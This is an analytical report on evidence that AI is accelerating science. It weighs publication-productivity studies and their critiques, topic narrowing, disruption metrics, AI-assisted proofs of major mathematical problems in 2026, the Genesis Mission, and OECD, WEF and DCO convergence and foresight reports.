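The lower figure for physical sciences in 2025 does not mean that use fell, because it excludes computer science, which raises the first figure. In 2024, 23.5% of computer science works used AI. In Stanford HAI's data, AI-related publications in the natural sciences grew by 26% in 2025, to about 80,000. They made up 6.8% of the total, up from less than 1% in 2010.

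Actual use is probably higher, because many scientists who use AI do not mention it in their abstracts. When Castro-Torres and colleagues checked about 348,000 articles from the journal PLOS ONE, they found AI methods in 2.1% of the abstracts but 7.6% of the full texts. Even in the full text, scientists may not mention that a chatbot wrote some of their code.

These counts are good evidence that scientists are adopting AI quickly, but they don't reliably show whether discovery is speeding up. A scientist who tries AI and gains nothing from it adds as much to the total as one who makes a breakthrough with it.

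### Whether AI users publish more

The best-known study of this question is *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, *Science*, 2025). The researchers analysed 2.1 million preprints, papers posted online before peer review, from January 2018 to June 2024. They compared the words in each abstract with those in older abstracts and in GPT-3.5 rewrites of those older abstracts, and flagged the ones that appeared to be written with a language model's help. They took the month of an author's first flagged abstract as the month the author began using a language model.

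After authors adopted language models, their output rose relative to that of similar authors with no flagged papers. The increase was 36.2% on arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science), 52.9% on bioRxiv (biology) and 59.8% on SSRN (social science). It reached 89.3% among biologists with Asian names at Asian institutions, which makes sense if language models save the most time for people writing in a second language.

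Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026), in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models*, found a flaw in how the study dated authors' adoption of AI. If a detector flagged one paper in ten at random, an author who posted five papers in a month would have a 41% chance of seeming to adopt AI that month, compared with 10% for an author who posted one. The month before adoption contains no flagged papers by definition, so authors tend to post fewer papers that month. Their output therefore seems to rise afterwards even if nothing has changed.

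Renault and colleagues showed that this matters in practice by replacing the detector with a search for the words "data", "paper" or "find". Authors seemed to become about 45% more productive after first using one of these words, compared with 43% under the team's version of the real detector. Using the word "data" does not make anyone more productive, so the original method cannot by itself show that language models do.

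Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2026) accept the flaw in their reply, *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity*, but argue that it explains only part of the increase. When they compared their detector with random flags that were equally common, output after adoption was still 13% higher with the detector, or 20% with a stricter threshold. A deliberately cautious comparison gave about 7%. They do not claim that any of these increases is causal, because researchers who are about to write more papers may also be keener to try a language model.

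The total number of papers also suggests that the early effect was modest. Contaldi (2026) found that arXiv submissions outside computer science grew by 8.1% a year from January 2022 to November 2025, about as fast as before ChatGPT. If a third of authors had become 36% more productive, total output would have risen by an extra 12%, which would probably have been visible.

A clear jump did come after AI companies released models in late 2025 that could work on long tasks with little supervision. From December 2025 to September 2026, submissions outside computer science were 17% above their earlier trend. The size of the jump varied greatly by field:

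| Field, excluding papers also listed under computer science | Submissions compared with trend |
|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27% above |
| Quantum physics | 18% above |
| Condensed matter physics | 12% above |
| Astrophysics | 9% above |
| Quantitative biology | 12% below |

Mathematicians posted 3,945 papers in September 2025 and 8,203 a year later. This is a recent change, since *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) found less sign of language models in mathematics papers than in computer science papers up to September 2024. About two-thirds of the growth came from an increase in the number of authors, and only a small part came from people posting huge numbers of papers.

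Contaldi suggests the jump was largest in fields where researchers can do all their work at a desk. Particle physics is a useful test because its theorists and experimenters share conferences and funders. Growth in theory papers rose from 4.3% in 2025 to 21.6% in 2026, while growth in experimental papers fell from 13.8% to 10.6%. This fits the view that slow physical steps limit what AI can speed up, although one of Contaldi's measures did not show a clear difference between the two groups.

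### Why more papers may not mean more progress

Contaldi used Claude to gather the data, run the analysis and draft the paper on arXiv submissions. This took about 3.75 hours instead of an estimated week or more, which saved time but also shows how little work some kinds of paper now take. In October 2026, arXiv limited each submitter to two new papers a month, citing an increase in thin, fragmented and machine-written work.

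Good writing has also become a less reliable sign of good research. Kusumegi and colleagues found that more complex prose was associated with a higher chance of publication in a peer-reviewed journal or conference for papers written without a language model, but a lower chance for papers written with one. Editors who used polished prose to choose which papers to focus on may now have to read more papers closely.

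Retractions are a more direct sign of trouble, although only the worst papers are retracted. In dentistry, Castro-Torres and colleagues estimated 0.92 retractions per 1,000 papers that used AI and 0.44 per 1,000 that used other methods. AI papers had higher retraction rates in every social science and humanities field and in nearly every other health field. But they had the highest rate in only four of 17 fields in the physical sciences and engineering, so AI does not seem to make research unreliable everywhere. Some of the difference may come from who chooses to use AI, or how closely others examine their work.

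### Whether AI narrows what scientists study

*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) examines how AI affects individual careers and science as a whole. It covers 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. *Nature* published it in January 2026.

The researchers trained a language model to recognise papers that used AI from their titles and abstracts. On papers that experts had labelled, it scored 0.875 on a scale where 1 means no missed papers and no false alarms. It identified 310,957 AI papers, or 0.75% of the total.

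| Measure | Result for AI users or AI papers |
|---|---|
| Papers per scientist per year | 3.02 times as many |
| Citations per scientist per year | 4.84 times as many |
| Average time to first lead a project | 7.33 years instead of 8.70 |
| Range of topics | 4.63% narrower |
| Citations between papers that cite the same work | 22% fewer |

Hao and colleagues measured the range of topics using software that represents each paper as a point in a 768-dimensional space, with similar papers close together. They then compared how widely sampled batches of AI papers and other papers spread out. AI papers covered a narrower range in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of over 200 subfields. They were more common in areas with plenty of data, which may explain the narrower range.

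The last row of the table concerns what happens after publication. In a new field, papers that build on the same earlier work usually cite one another. Papers that build on an AI paper do this less often, and some cover almost the same ground without citing each other. Hao and colleagues call such groups of papers "lonely crowds".

### Whether AI causes these differences

The threefold difference in output is too large to credit to AI alone. Well-funded laboratories can afford more staff and more computing, so they would probably publish more even without AI. Hao and colleagues still found an advantage when they compared scientists with similar early careers. They take this as a sign that AI contributes, but acknowledge that they cannot fully establish cause and effect. A large experiment that randomly assigned AI tools to scientists would be much better evidence, which is why the withdrawn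 study of industrial materials scientists seemed so valuable.

The way the study classifies scientists may also exaggerate the difference. In at least part of the analysis, a scientist counts as an AI user after publishing a single AI paper, and people who publish more have more chances to do so. Suppose half of scientists write 10 papers and half write 30, and 1% of all papers use AI at random. The AI users will have written about 30% more papers on average than the others, even though AI had no effect. This bias resembles the problem Renault and colleagues found in the study of language models, but it is much too small to explain a threefold difference.

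The narrower range of topics is easier to believe, because Castro-Torres and colleagues found something similar with different data and methods. In most fields, the share of papers on the five most popular topics was about 20 percentage points higher among AI papers. But neither study shows that science as a whole has become narrower. If 100 chemists study 50 topics and ten more join them, all using AI on the same topic, the field still covers at least 50 topics. It would cover fewer only if AI drew people away from some topics and left nobody studying them.

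AI may also affect what scientists read differently from what they choose to study. Kusumegi and colleagues found that authors who adopted language models cited more books, newer work and slightly less famous papers. A biologist could use a chatbot to find a wider range of literature and still choose a project because a large dataset is available for it.

There is less evidence for the convergence theory's prediction that AI connects distant fields. Almost 75% of AI papers cite at least one work from computer science, compared with under 30% of other papers. However, Castro-Torres and colleagues found that in most fields, AI papers were no more likely than others to cite work from outside fields other than computer science. Duede and colleagues found that as AI spread through a field, the field's AI papers became more like computer science papers and less like the rest of its research. So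 far, AI seems to have linked many fields to computer science more than to one another.

### Whether research is becoming less disruptive

Another way to assess progress is to look at whether new papers replace older ones or merely add to them. The disruption index does this by sorting later papers into three groups: those that cite the new paper but none of its references (i), those that cite both (j), and those that cite only its references (k).

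disruption index = (i − j) ÷ (i + j + k)

If 60 later papers cite only a new paper, 20 cite both it and the earlier work it builds on, and 20 cite only the earlier work, the new paper's CD index, a measure of disruption, is (60 − 20) ÷ 100 = 0.4. The index is 1 if later researchers cite only the new paper, as if it had made the earlier work obsolete, and −1 if they always cite the two together. In 2023, Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reported in *Nature* that the average index had fallen steeply over several decades for both papers and patents.

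Holst and colleagues dispute this in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (2024), pointing to papers whose reference lists are missing from the database. When a paper's references are missing, the database can't show later work citing them, so j and k are both zero and the paper gets a perfect score of 1. If missing lists are more common for older papers, the average score will fall as record-keeping improves.

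An invented example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose every paper has a true score of 0.05, but 20% of papers from 1950 and 2% of those from 2010 have no reference list. The average score would fall from 0.24 in 1950 to about 0.07 in 2010, even though research had not become any less disruptive.

*Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025) replies that Holst and colleagues' own corrected models still show a statistically significant decline. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (2026), an inventory of research on the question, includes a study by Yu and colleagues of 114 million papers, which found a decline in several databases after checking for missing references and for the general rise in citations. Average disruptiveness has therefore probably fallen, but by less than the first estimates suggested.

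Even an undisputed decline would be weak evidence about AI's effect, because it began decades before most scientists used AI. The usual version of the index also needs five years of citations, so nobody can calculate it for papers from 2026 until about 2031. The index is a poor guide to value, too, because a biologist who cites both AlphaFold and the earlier methods it built on lowers AlphaFold's score, however useful it was.

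### The mathematical results of 2026

Mathematics provides much better evidence, because a proof either works or doesn't, and mathematicians had agreed which problems were important long before AI could solve them. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for solving each of seven problems. By the end of 2025, mathematicians had solved one. In 2026, AI helped solve two more in less than three months.

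The more famous of the two is the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859. Prime numbers become rarer as numbers get larger, and a formula estimates how many primes there are below any given number. The hypothesis sets a tight limit on how far that estimate can be from the true count.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's model Claude. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge steered the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof is written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. It is 17 million lines long, which is probably more Lean code than people have ever written,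 according to Williams' *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026).

A Lean check doesn't show that the formal statement matches the intended theorem. As the mathematician Yates (2026) explained in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* on the day of the announcement, experts still had to confirm that the statement proved in Lean was really the Riemann hypothesis. Two organisations that support Lean and its library of mathematics endorsed the proof the next day, after independent mathematicians had run it through several checkers.

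The other prize problem concerns the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. OpenAI released a solution in September 2026, and Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger one on the same day as the Riemann proof.

AI also settled several questions outside the prize list:

- **The smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture.** An internal OpenAI model disproved it in papers dated 4 December, as GeekRadar reported in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026). The model found four-dimensional shapes that can be stretched into an ordinary sphere, but never in a perfectly smooth way. Lean has confirmed the main result.
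- **The 3SUM and all-pairs shortest paths hypotheses.** The first says that no method of finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero can be much faster than about n² steps for n numbers. The second sets a similar limit of n³ for finding the shortest routes between all points in a network. Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, refuted both by lowering the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995. An internal Anthropic model produced the original proof, which they simplified and strengthened.
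- **The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture.** It concerns yes-or-no questions about random data. For most inputs, a quantum computer cannot answer with exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer needs. A system built by the start-up Physical Superintelligence, using an unreleased Anthropic model, found a proof on the third day of a run. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who co-proposed the conjecture, wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that human experts had gone through the proof and understood it.

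These results are validated findings, not just more papers, and together they are strong evidence that discovery has sped up in mathematics and theoretical computer science. They do not show how much mathematics as a whole has sped up, because famous problems attract unusual amounts of effort and computing. They also do not show how many of the thousands of extra papers on arXiv contain anything important.

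It is also debatable how much mathematicians have learned from the Riemann proof. Alpöge's attempt at a version for human readers passed 250,000 pages, and Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, quotes Alpöge as calling it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Mathematicians can still use the result, since many existing theorems that assumed the hypothesis are now proved. But they often value a proof mainly for its ideas, and extracting those may take years.

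### What the proofs mean for laboratory science

Some of these results have little direct practical use. Lowering the 3SUM exponent from 2 to 1.9992 cuts the number of steps by less than 2% for a list of a billion numbers, and the new method's extra complexity could easily cancel that gain. The Aaronson-Ambainis proof could save quantum researchers some effort by ruling out one kind of exponential advantage, but it does not make quantum computers better at chemistry.

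The results matter more as evidence of what AI can do. A system that finds an argument experts missed for 167 years might also find a better experiment or a pattern in old data. If a shortage of good ideas is the main thing slowing a laboratory, the proofs are a reason to expect faster progress there too.

Biologists often lack the data to work out an answer by reasoning alone, and testing an idea in a laboratory takes far longer than checking a mathematical proof. According to Stanford HAI, this gap between what AI can propose and what scientists can feasibly test recurs across the sciences.

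The laboratory sciences have not yet had a comparable run of results. AlphaFold changed which proteins biologists study, but its effect on the overall pace of biology is much less clear. The proofs therefore make it more likely that AI will soon speed up the thinking in every science, but they are only weak evidence about how soon experiments will speed up too.

### The Genesis Mission

In November 2025, President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which aims to use AI to double the productivity and impact of American research within a decade. The Department of Energy runs the mission and plans to connect its supercomputers, data and laboratories with AI models.

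The Genesis Mission had selected 297 projects by the end of its first round of awards, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards* (2026). EconoTimes' *Nvidia says Genesis Mission has launched hundreds of projects* reported that they came from more than 5,000 proposals, the largest response in the department's history. The department also says it has secured billions of dollars in partnerships with companies. These figures show the size of the effort but don't show whether research has become more productive.

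Zhang (2026), in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, writes that Darío Gil, who leads the mission, disputed reports that his office was diverting research funds to it. If the mission did take money from other research, a fair assessment of its results would have to subtract whatever that research would have discovered.

Doubling in ten years requires growth of 7.2% a year, and how hard that is depends on the measure. Submissions to arXiv have grown by about 9% a year for three decades, so they could double in eight years without growing any faster. By contrast, Bloom and colleagues estimated that US research productivity had been falling by about 5.3% a year. If that decline continued, productivity would be 42% lower after a decade, so reaching double today's level would require about 3.4 times the productivity expected on that trend.

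A fairer test would compare the funded projects with proposals that narrowly missed funding. The two groups should be similar in quality, so a large difference in their later results would probably be due to the mission. Independent laboratories could repeat a random sample of findings from each group, and the department could compare how many held up for each dollar spent. This would show whether the mission was helping, though not whether all American research had doubled its productivity.

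## How the OECD and other official bodies describe convergence

Official bodies were urging governments to fund convergence long before the Genesis Mission. The best-known early report is more than 20 years old, so readers can now compare its predictions with what happened. Newer reports from the OECD and others contain fewer predictions and more advice about institutions, training and regulation.

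### The predictions of 2002

The 2002 report *Converging Technologies for Improving Human Performance*, edited by Mihail Roco and William Bainbridge of the US National Science Foundation, popularised the idea of convergence. It listed 20 benefits that combining four fields, including nanotechnology and cognitive science, could bring within about 20 years. The table shows how five of these benefits had turned out by late 2026.

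| Prediction for about 2022 | Situation in late 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Fast brain-machine interfaces transform factory work and control cars | Mainly medical devices and simple consumer headsets | Wrong |
| Wearable sensors tell everyone about their health, nearby pollutants and local businesses | Watches track heart rhythm and phones find businesses, but few people carry a pollutant sensor | Mostly right |
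| Builders make everything from homes to aircraft out of materials with exactly the desired properties | Researchers can aim for a property but often miss | Wrong |
| Control over human, animal and plant genetics brings great benefits and wide ethical agreement | Gene-editing treatments and edited crops exist, but ethical disputes continue | Half right |
| Scientists borrow methods from other sciences, such as language processing for genetics | Language-model methods are common in protein and genome research | Right |

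The least accurate prediction was that brain-machine interfaces would transform factories by 2022. The OECD gives examples such as headphones that estimate the wearer's concentration from electrical activity at the scalp. It also cites an estimate that the world market will reach $6.2 billion by 2030, which is small for a technology that was expected to have such a large effect. Implants that let people control a computer pick up clearer signals, but they require brain surgery and few patients have them.

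The last prediction is the most relevant to the pace of discovery, and it was very good. AlphaFold 2, which came out within the 20-year period, and the later genome model Evo 2 both use methods from language processing. But Roco and Bainbridge's report does not include an estimate of how much faster research would become as a result.

These verdicts are debatable because the predictions are vague. If "everyone" means every person on Earth, the prediction about wearable sensors was wrong. A prediction that 100,000 people would control machines through brain implants by 2022 would have been much easier to score. The report also made its predictions conditional on the right decisions and investments, so a defender could blame any failure on a lack of funding. Five predictions out of 20 are too few to judge the whole list.

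### The OECD's four cases

The OECD's chapter on convergence, part of its *Science, Technology and Innovation Outlook 2025*, covers synthetic biology, neurotechnology, quantum technologies and Earth observation from space. Each field centres on something that no single discipline can master: the genome, the brain, the atom or space. The OECD argues that these shared technical problems help bring specialists together and keep them working together.

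Robotics and materials science appear only as parts of these cases. In synthetic biology, for example, robots run the experiments in biofoundries, and neural networks predict the properties of plastics that microbes could make. Scientists have also engineered bacteria to form films that can filter water, though the OECD warns that such organisms could harm natural microbial communities if they escaped.

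In neurotechnology, AI can make an existing treatment respond to changes in the patient's brain activity. Some people with Parkinson's disease have an implant that stimulates part of the brain to control their symptoms. In a closed-loop version, software reads the brain's signals and adjusts the stimulation from moment to moment. This requires an implant that can sense as well as stimulate, software that can interpret the signals, and enough neuroscience to know which signals matter.

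A new field such as quantum technology can depend heavily on ordinary engineering. Superconducting cables for quantum computers cost about €3,000 a metre and come from a single supplier in Japan, according to a 2023 source that the OECD cites. A better algorithm would not help a laboratory that was waiting for cables. The OECD acknowledges that the links between quantum technology and other fields have yet to produce market-ready products.

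Earth observation is closer to everyday use. The European satellite Φ-sat-1 uses AI to discard cloudy images before sending the rest to the ground. If two-thirds of its images were cloudy, it could send three times as many useful ones over the same radio link. NASA and IBM have developed Prithvi, an AI model that fills in the parts of an image hidden by cloud. The filled-in parts are predictions, so they could miss a new flood or fire.

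This case also has slow steps. Optical technology improves faster than engineers can redesign satellites to use it. Many potential users of satellite data also do not trust an AI model's predictions, because they lack the ground measurements needed to check them.

### The churning wheel

The OECD describes convergence as a churning wheel. Fields of research, people with different kinds of expertise, and enabling technologies such as machine learning mix in convergence spaces, often in response to a need in the market or society. This produces new products, research fields and industries, along with knowledge and partnerships that make the spaces more valuable for the next round.

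This resembles Weitzman's model, in which each successful combination becomes an ingredient for others. But Weitzman specified how the number of combinations grows and what it costs to test them, whereas the OECD does not say how fast the wheel turns or how much each turn adds. Its diagram would look the same whether each turn produced 10% more discoveries than the last, which would accelerate research, or 10% fewer, which would slow it down.

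The OECD's main example of a convergence space is Israel's National Bioconvergence Program, which began in 2022 and combines biology with engineering and computing. The government plans to spend about $400 million over a decade and expects this to attract about $200 million from the private sector.

| Pillar | What it supports | Reported spending or results |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Applied projects across disciplines, with advanced equipment | No figure |
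| Industrial research and development | Start-ups, established companies and consortia | Over $80 million and dozens of new companies |
| Infrastructure | Laboratories that help companies with fermentation, prototypes and small production runs | "Significant" public investment |
| People | Training and team-building | Over $2 million for more than 1,000 people |
| Regulation | Guidance for companies seeking approval of complex health and food products | World-first approvals for an alternative milk and cultured beef |

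The amount for training is surprisingly small, given that biofoundries already struggle to find staff who know more than one discipline. It is about $2,000 a person, which might pay for a short course but not for a degree in a second discipline, and is about a fortieth of the spending on industrial research.

It is also unclear how much the programme has sped up discovery. The information comes from the Israel Innovation Authority, a government agency that promotes the country's technology sector. Aleph Farms, the company behind the cultured beef, started in 2017, five years before the programme. Quicker approval may well have helped the company reach customers, but the original idea did not come from the programme.

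### Advice to governments and the evidence for it

The OECD advises governments to do three main things:

1. Fund research that combines disciplines deeply, including the humanities and social sciences.
2. Build convergence spaces and shared resources such as databases, with access rules and funding suited to each case.
3. Look ahead and adapt regulation, for example through "sandboxes" in which companies test products under relaxed rules and close supervision.

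The case for the third recommendation is the clearest. The OECD suggests classifying products that combine two technologies according to their risk, because such products may fall under two sets of rules or fit neither. For example, a headset that reads brain activity could be a medical device if it treats depression and a consumer gadget if it helps the wearer relax, although it collects the same sensitive data in both cases.

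Spending more on convergence spaces is harder to justify. The OECD (2025) reports that government funding for research and development fell by 1.9% across OECD countries in 2024, so money for a new institute may have to come from existing research. To decide whether that is worthwhile, a government needs to know what the institute would add and what the other research would have produced.

The OECD acknowledges that the empirical basis for policy on convergence, "while growing, is arguably still limited". Most of its examples are institutions it regards as successful, such as the Wyss Center in Geneva, which brings together neuroscientists, engineers, surgeons and business specialists. If ten of 20 research institutes that house their disciplines together succeed, and ten of 20 that keep them apart also succeed, then housing them together makes no difference. But a report on only the first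 ten successes could easily give the impression that it does.

The chapter is therefore more useful as a guide to what governments could try than as evidence of what works. The OECD also says AI's role in driving convergence still needs research, though it thinks "the logic and early experience" support the idea that AI will speed up convergence.

### The assessment of synthetic biology

In December 2025, the OECD published *Synthetic biology, AI and automation*, a more detailed study of one of its cases. The study describes several ways in which these technologies are already being combined and how each could develop. It also identifies the problems they could create for governments and suggests policies for each.

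The study follows a general OECD framework for emerging technologies. Under this framework, governments should set out the values to guide innovation, study where a technology may be heading, involve the public and other interested groups early, keep regulation adaptable and cooperate internationally. It is a method for choosing policies, so it does not require an estimate of how fast the technology will advance.

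The main governance questions concern biosecurity and safety, the supply of data, and human oversight. Addressing them often conflicts with the aim of faster research. Publishing a powerful protein-design model lets other scientists check and improve it, but someone could also use it to design something dangerous. A self-driving laboratory runs faster without people involved, but people can stop an unsafe experiment or notice a mistake.

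A company that controls a large biological database could limit who can train useful models on it, and poor records could mislead anyone who trains on it. The OECD therefore wants clearer rules on data ownership, quality and sharing. These rules might make research faster as well as safer, since a laboratory could combine data from several sources without first working out what each measurement meant.

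The OECD page for a webinar on the study states that convergence "is accelerating the pace of innovation" in synthetic biology, but gives no rate. The study recommends monitoring how the technology develops. Such monitoring could help establish a rate if governments agreed on what to measure.

A follow-up in May 2026 found that many governments were not well prepared for this work. According to the OECD, these governments' capacity to study emerging technologies is fragmented, they consult the public only occasionally, and their regulators struggle with technologies that cross sectors. Sarliève and García wrote the follow-up to inform an OECD Recommendation on biotechnology, due by the end of 2026. Such recommendations are not legally binding, but member countries are expected to try to follow them.

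### What horizon scanning can detect

Governments often look for emerging technologies through horizon scanning, the systematic search for early signs of important change. A team might read the scientific literature, search patents, survey experts and compare its findings with earlier scans. It then decides which signs matter and what they could mean for policy.

The OECD's *Building capacity in technology horizon scanning* (2026) reviews 129 horizon-scanning exercises from 2020 to 2025, run by organisations ranging from government units to international initiatives. Fraunhofer ISI, a German research institute, contributed to the review by collecting and comparing 64 publicly available scans, as described in its *Scan of scans*. The review's priority technologies include advanced materials, quantum technologies and bioengineering, which the OECD considers important for security, resilience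 and sustainability.

Agreement between scans is weaker evidence than it seems. Many teams read the same papers and one another's reports. If 50 teams name quantum technology, they may be repeating a few original judgements. A technology can also appear on many lists because it would matter greatly if it worked, even if most experts think it probably won't work soon.

The OECD also warns that early signs are hard to interpret, partly because few new ideas turn out to be important. Suppose a team looks at 1,000 new research topics, of which ten will eventually matter. If it flags eight of those ten and wrongly flags just 5% of the others, its list will contain about 58 topics, and only about one in seven will matter. The list is still useful, because a government can study 58 topics much more easily than 1,000, but funding them all as future breakthroughs would be a mistake.

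AI could help foresight teams scan more material. The OECD and World Economic Forum's *AI in Strategic Foresight* (2025) surveyed foresight practitioners and found that most used AI for research and to automate analysis, while fewer used it as a creative partner in designing scenarios. Respondents' concerns included AI's reliability and a lack of technical skills.

AI may also make emerging fields harder to identify. Analysts often look for a rapid rise in the number of papers, but the recent jump in mathematics papers on arXiv followed the release of more capable AI systems. A program that only counted papers could misclassify a change in how people work as a new field of research.

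### The World Economic Forum and Capgemini

The World Economic Forum writes its convergence reports with Capgemini, a consulting and technology services company. They published the first in 2025 and the second in April 2026. The reports examine eight areas of technology, including AI, robotics, biotechnology, advanced materials, spatial computing and next-generation energy. The second draws on case studies from 12 sectors. The Forum describes the evidence as two years of expert interviews, workshops and case studies.

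The reports use two main tools. The first is a sequence of combination, convergence and compounding. To make an electric car, for example, engineers combine batteries, motors and software. Carmakers, energy suppliers and software companies then start to work in one another's markets. As more people buy the cars, it becomes worthwhile to build more chargers and battery factories, which makes the cars more attractive.

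The second tool is a maturity index, which tracks how technologies move from experiments to practical use. It can help a company decide whether to combine two technologies now or wait. But the index doesn't measure the pace of discovery. A robot's maturity rises when it becomes reliable enough to sell, even if nobody has discovered anything new that year.

Electric cars also show why a technology's maturity is not enough to predict when people will adopt it. They first appeared in the late 19th century, but adoption stalled for decades because batteries were poor and no wider system existed for making, charging and maintaining the cars. According to the preface to the 2026 report, on the World Economic Forum website, convergent innovation "does not unfold on a predictable schedule".

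The reports' main claim is that companies and countries gain an advantage by combining technologies and using them on a large scale. This may be true, but Capgemini has a commercial interest in the claim because companies pay Capgemini to help them do this. Its chief executive, Aiman Ezzat, co-signed the preface and said at the launch that competitive advantage increasingly depends on integrating technologies, teams and partners. The claim would be more convincing if the reports compared companies that had tried this, including those that had failed, with similar companies that had not.

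Competitive advantage is also relative, so a drug company that combines AI and robotics well and wins half its rivals' customers gains a large advantage even if patients get no more new drugs than before. The World Economic Forum writes that time and materials are no longer the main bottlenecks to competitive advantage. That may be right for a factory choosing new software, but time is still a bottleneck for discovery when a phase 3 trial takes three years.

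### How to read "2.2 years"

The Digital Cooperation Organization (DCO), an intergovernmental body based in Saudi Arabia, is much more specific about timing. Its *Converging Frontier Technologies*, part of *Digital Economy Trends 2026*, gives convergence an "expected time to materialize" of 2.2 years. The trend includes AI-based drug discovery, robotic laboratories and several other combinations.

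In its summary of the trend, the DCO does not define "materialize" or explain how it arrived at the number. The number has one decimal place, so it may well be an average of survey answers, but the DCO mentions a survey only as the source of its list of what countries need in order to prepare, such as digital infrastructure and skills.

If the 2.2-year figure is an average, it could depend heavily on how an analyst converted ranges into numbers, and very different sets of answers could produce it. Suppose 20% of respondents expect convergence within a year, 55% in one to three years and 25% in more than three. Counting these groups as 0.5, 2 and 4 years gives an average of 2.2. Counting the last group as eight years instead gives 3.2. The average would also be 2.2 if 80% of respondents said one year and 20% said seven, although hardly anyone would then expect convergence in about two years.

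The DCO's other dates make the 2.2-year figure harder to interpret. The DCO lists events that could trigger the trend's rapid and widespread arrival. One of them, dated 2030, is a closed loop in materials research, in which AI proposes candidates, simulations screen them, robots make and test them, and the results improve the AI. But 2.2 years from 2026 is 2028, so the trend would arrive two years before one of its triggers.

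Much of this loop also exists already, at A-Lab and on the solar-cell line at Peking University. The DCO does not say whether convergence materialises once there is a working example, which this field already has, or only when most materials laboratories work this way, which may not happen even by 2030. Without that definition, its figure of 2.2 years cannot be checked.

### Measuring acceleration

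None of these bodies appears to have published an estimate of how much convergence speeds up discovery overall. The nearest figure in the OECD's chapter is the doubtful speed-up it cites from the Wisconsin enzyme study, a single project. The World Economic Forum measures maturity, and the DCO gives a date but does not estimate a rate.

They also do not seem to have compared converging fields with similar fields that are not converging. They need this comparison because research may speed up for other reasons, such as more funding or cheaper computing. Suppose a group of converging fields goes from 100 validated findings a year to 150, while similar fields go from 100 to 130. Convergence could then account for about 20 of the extra 50 findings, provided the two groups would otherwise have grown at the same rate. Someone who looked only at the first group might credit convergence with all 50.

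Choosing fields for such a comparison would be difficult because almost every science now uses some AI. But researchers could compare subfields that adopted a method early with those that adopted it late, much as Hill and Stein compared proteins with and without known structures before AlphaFold.

Foresight practitioners can reply that this criticism misunderstands their purpose. *Using foresight to anticipate emerging critical risks* (Polchar, 2024) proposes a method for the OECD that is meant to broaden the range of possibilities governments consider, rather than predict a single future. *Horizon Scanning in Foresight* (Cuhls, 2019) emphasises dialogue and its use in developing strategies and preparing decisions. For example, a ministry can check its safety rules for unstaffed laboratories without a predicted date.

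This is a good defence of foresight, but it does not cover every claim in these reports. The OECD states that convergence is accelerating innovation, and the DCO states that it will take 2.2 years. Both are factual claims that need evidence. The defence also works best when the same policy is sensible in every plausible future, as basic safety rules are.

Some decisions depend on how likely each future is. Suppose a ministry can spend its budget on either a large automated laboratory or training for scientists. The laboratory would produce benefits of $100 million if AI advances quickly but only $20 million if it advances slowly, while the training would produce $50 million either way. The laboratory has the higher expected benefit only if the chance of rapid progress is above 37.5%. Foresight can make the ministry aware of both futures, but the ministry needs a forecast of how likely they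 are to choose between the laboratory and the training.

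## Official scenarios of AI progress to 2030

A ministry deciding whether to fund an automated laboratory needs some idea of what AI will be able to do by the time the building opens. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), written for the OECD, describes four scenarios. *AI Scenarios 2030* (GO-Science, 2026), from the UK Government Office for Science, describes five. As is usual in foresight, both omit probabilities, but they contain enough detail to compare with events up to late 2026.

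### How the OECD researchers built their scenarios

Hobbs and colleagues reviewed the literature and interviewed nine specialists in computer science and robotics, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. They also extrapolated past trends and used foresight methods such as driver mapping, which sets out the forces that could speed up or slow down AI progress. An OECD expert group then reviewed the scenarios, which use evidence up to October 2025. The scenarios appear in a working paper, which gives its authors' views, not the official views of the OECD or its member countries.

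Much of the uncertainty concerns three drivers of AI progress. The computing power used to train leading models has more than quadrupled each year since 2010, and estimates suggest this could continue until about 2030, when electricity supply may start to limit it. Developers have also made rapid progress by training models on problems with checkable answers, but the resulting skills may not carry over to other work. Finally, AI might speed up its own development. Hobbs and colleagues cite trials of coding assistants with conflicting results. Programmers completed tasks 26% faster in one set of trials, but experienced developers were about 20% slower in another trial.

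The scenarios use nine OECD indicators that rate AI from 1 to 5, where 5 is roughly human level. The table shows the scores for late 2024 and hypothetical scores for 2030.

| Ability | Late 2024 | Progress stalls | Slows | Continues | Accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Social interaction | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Problem solving | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Creativity | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
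| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Vision | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Physical manipulation | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

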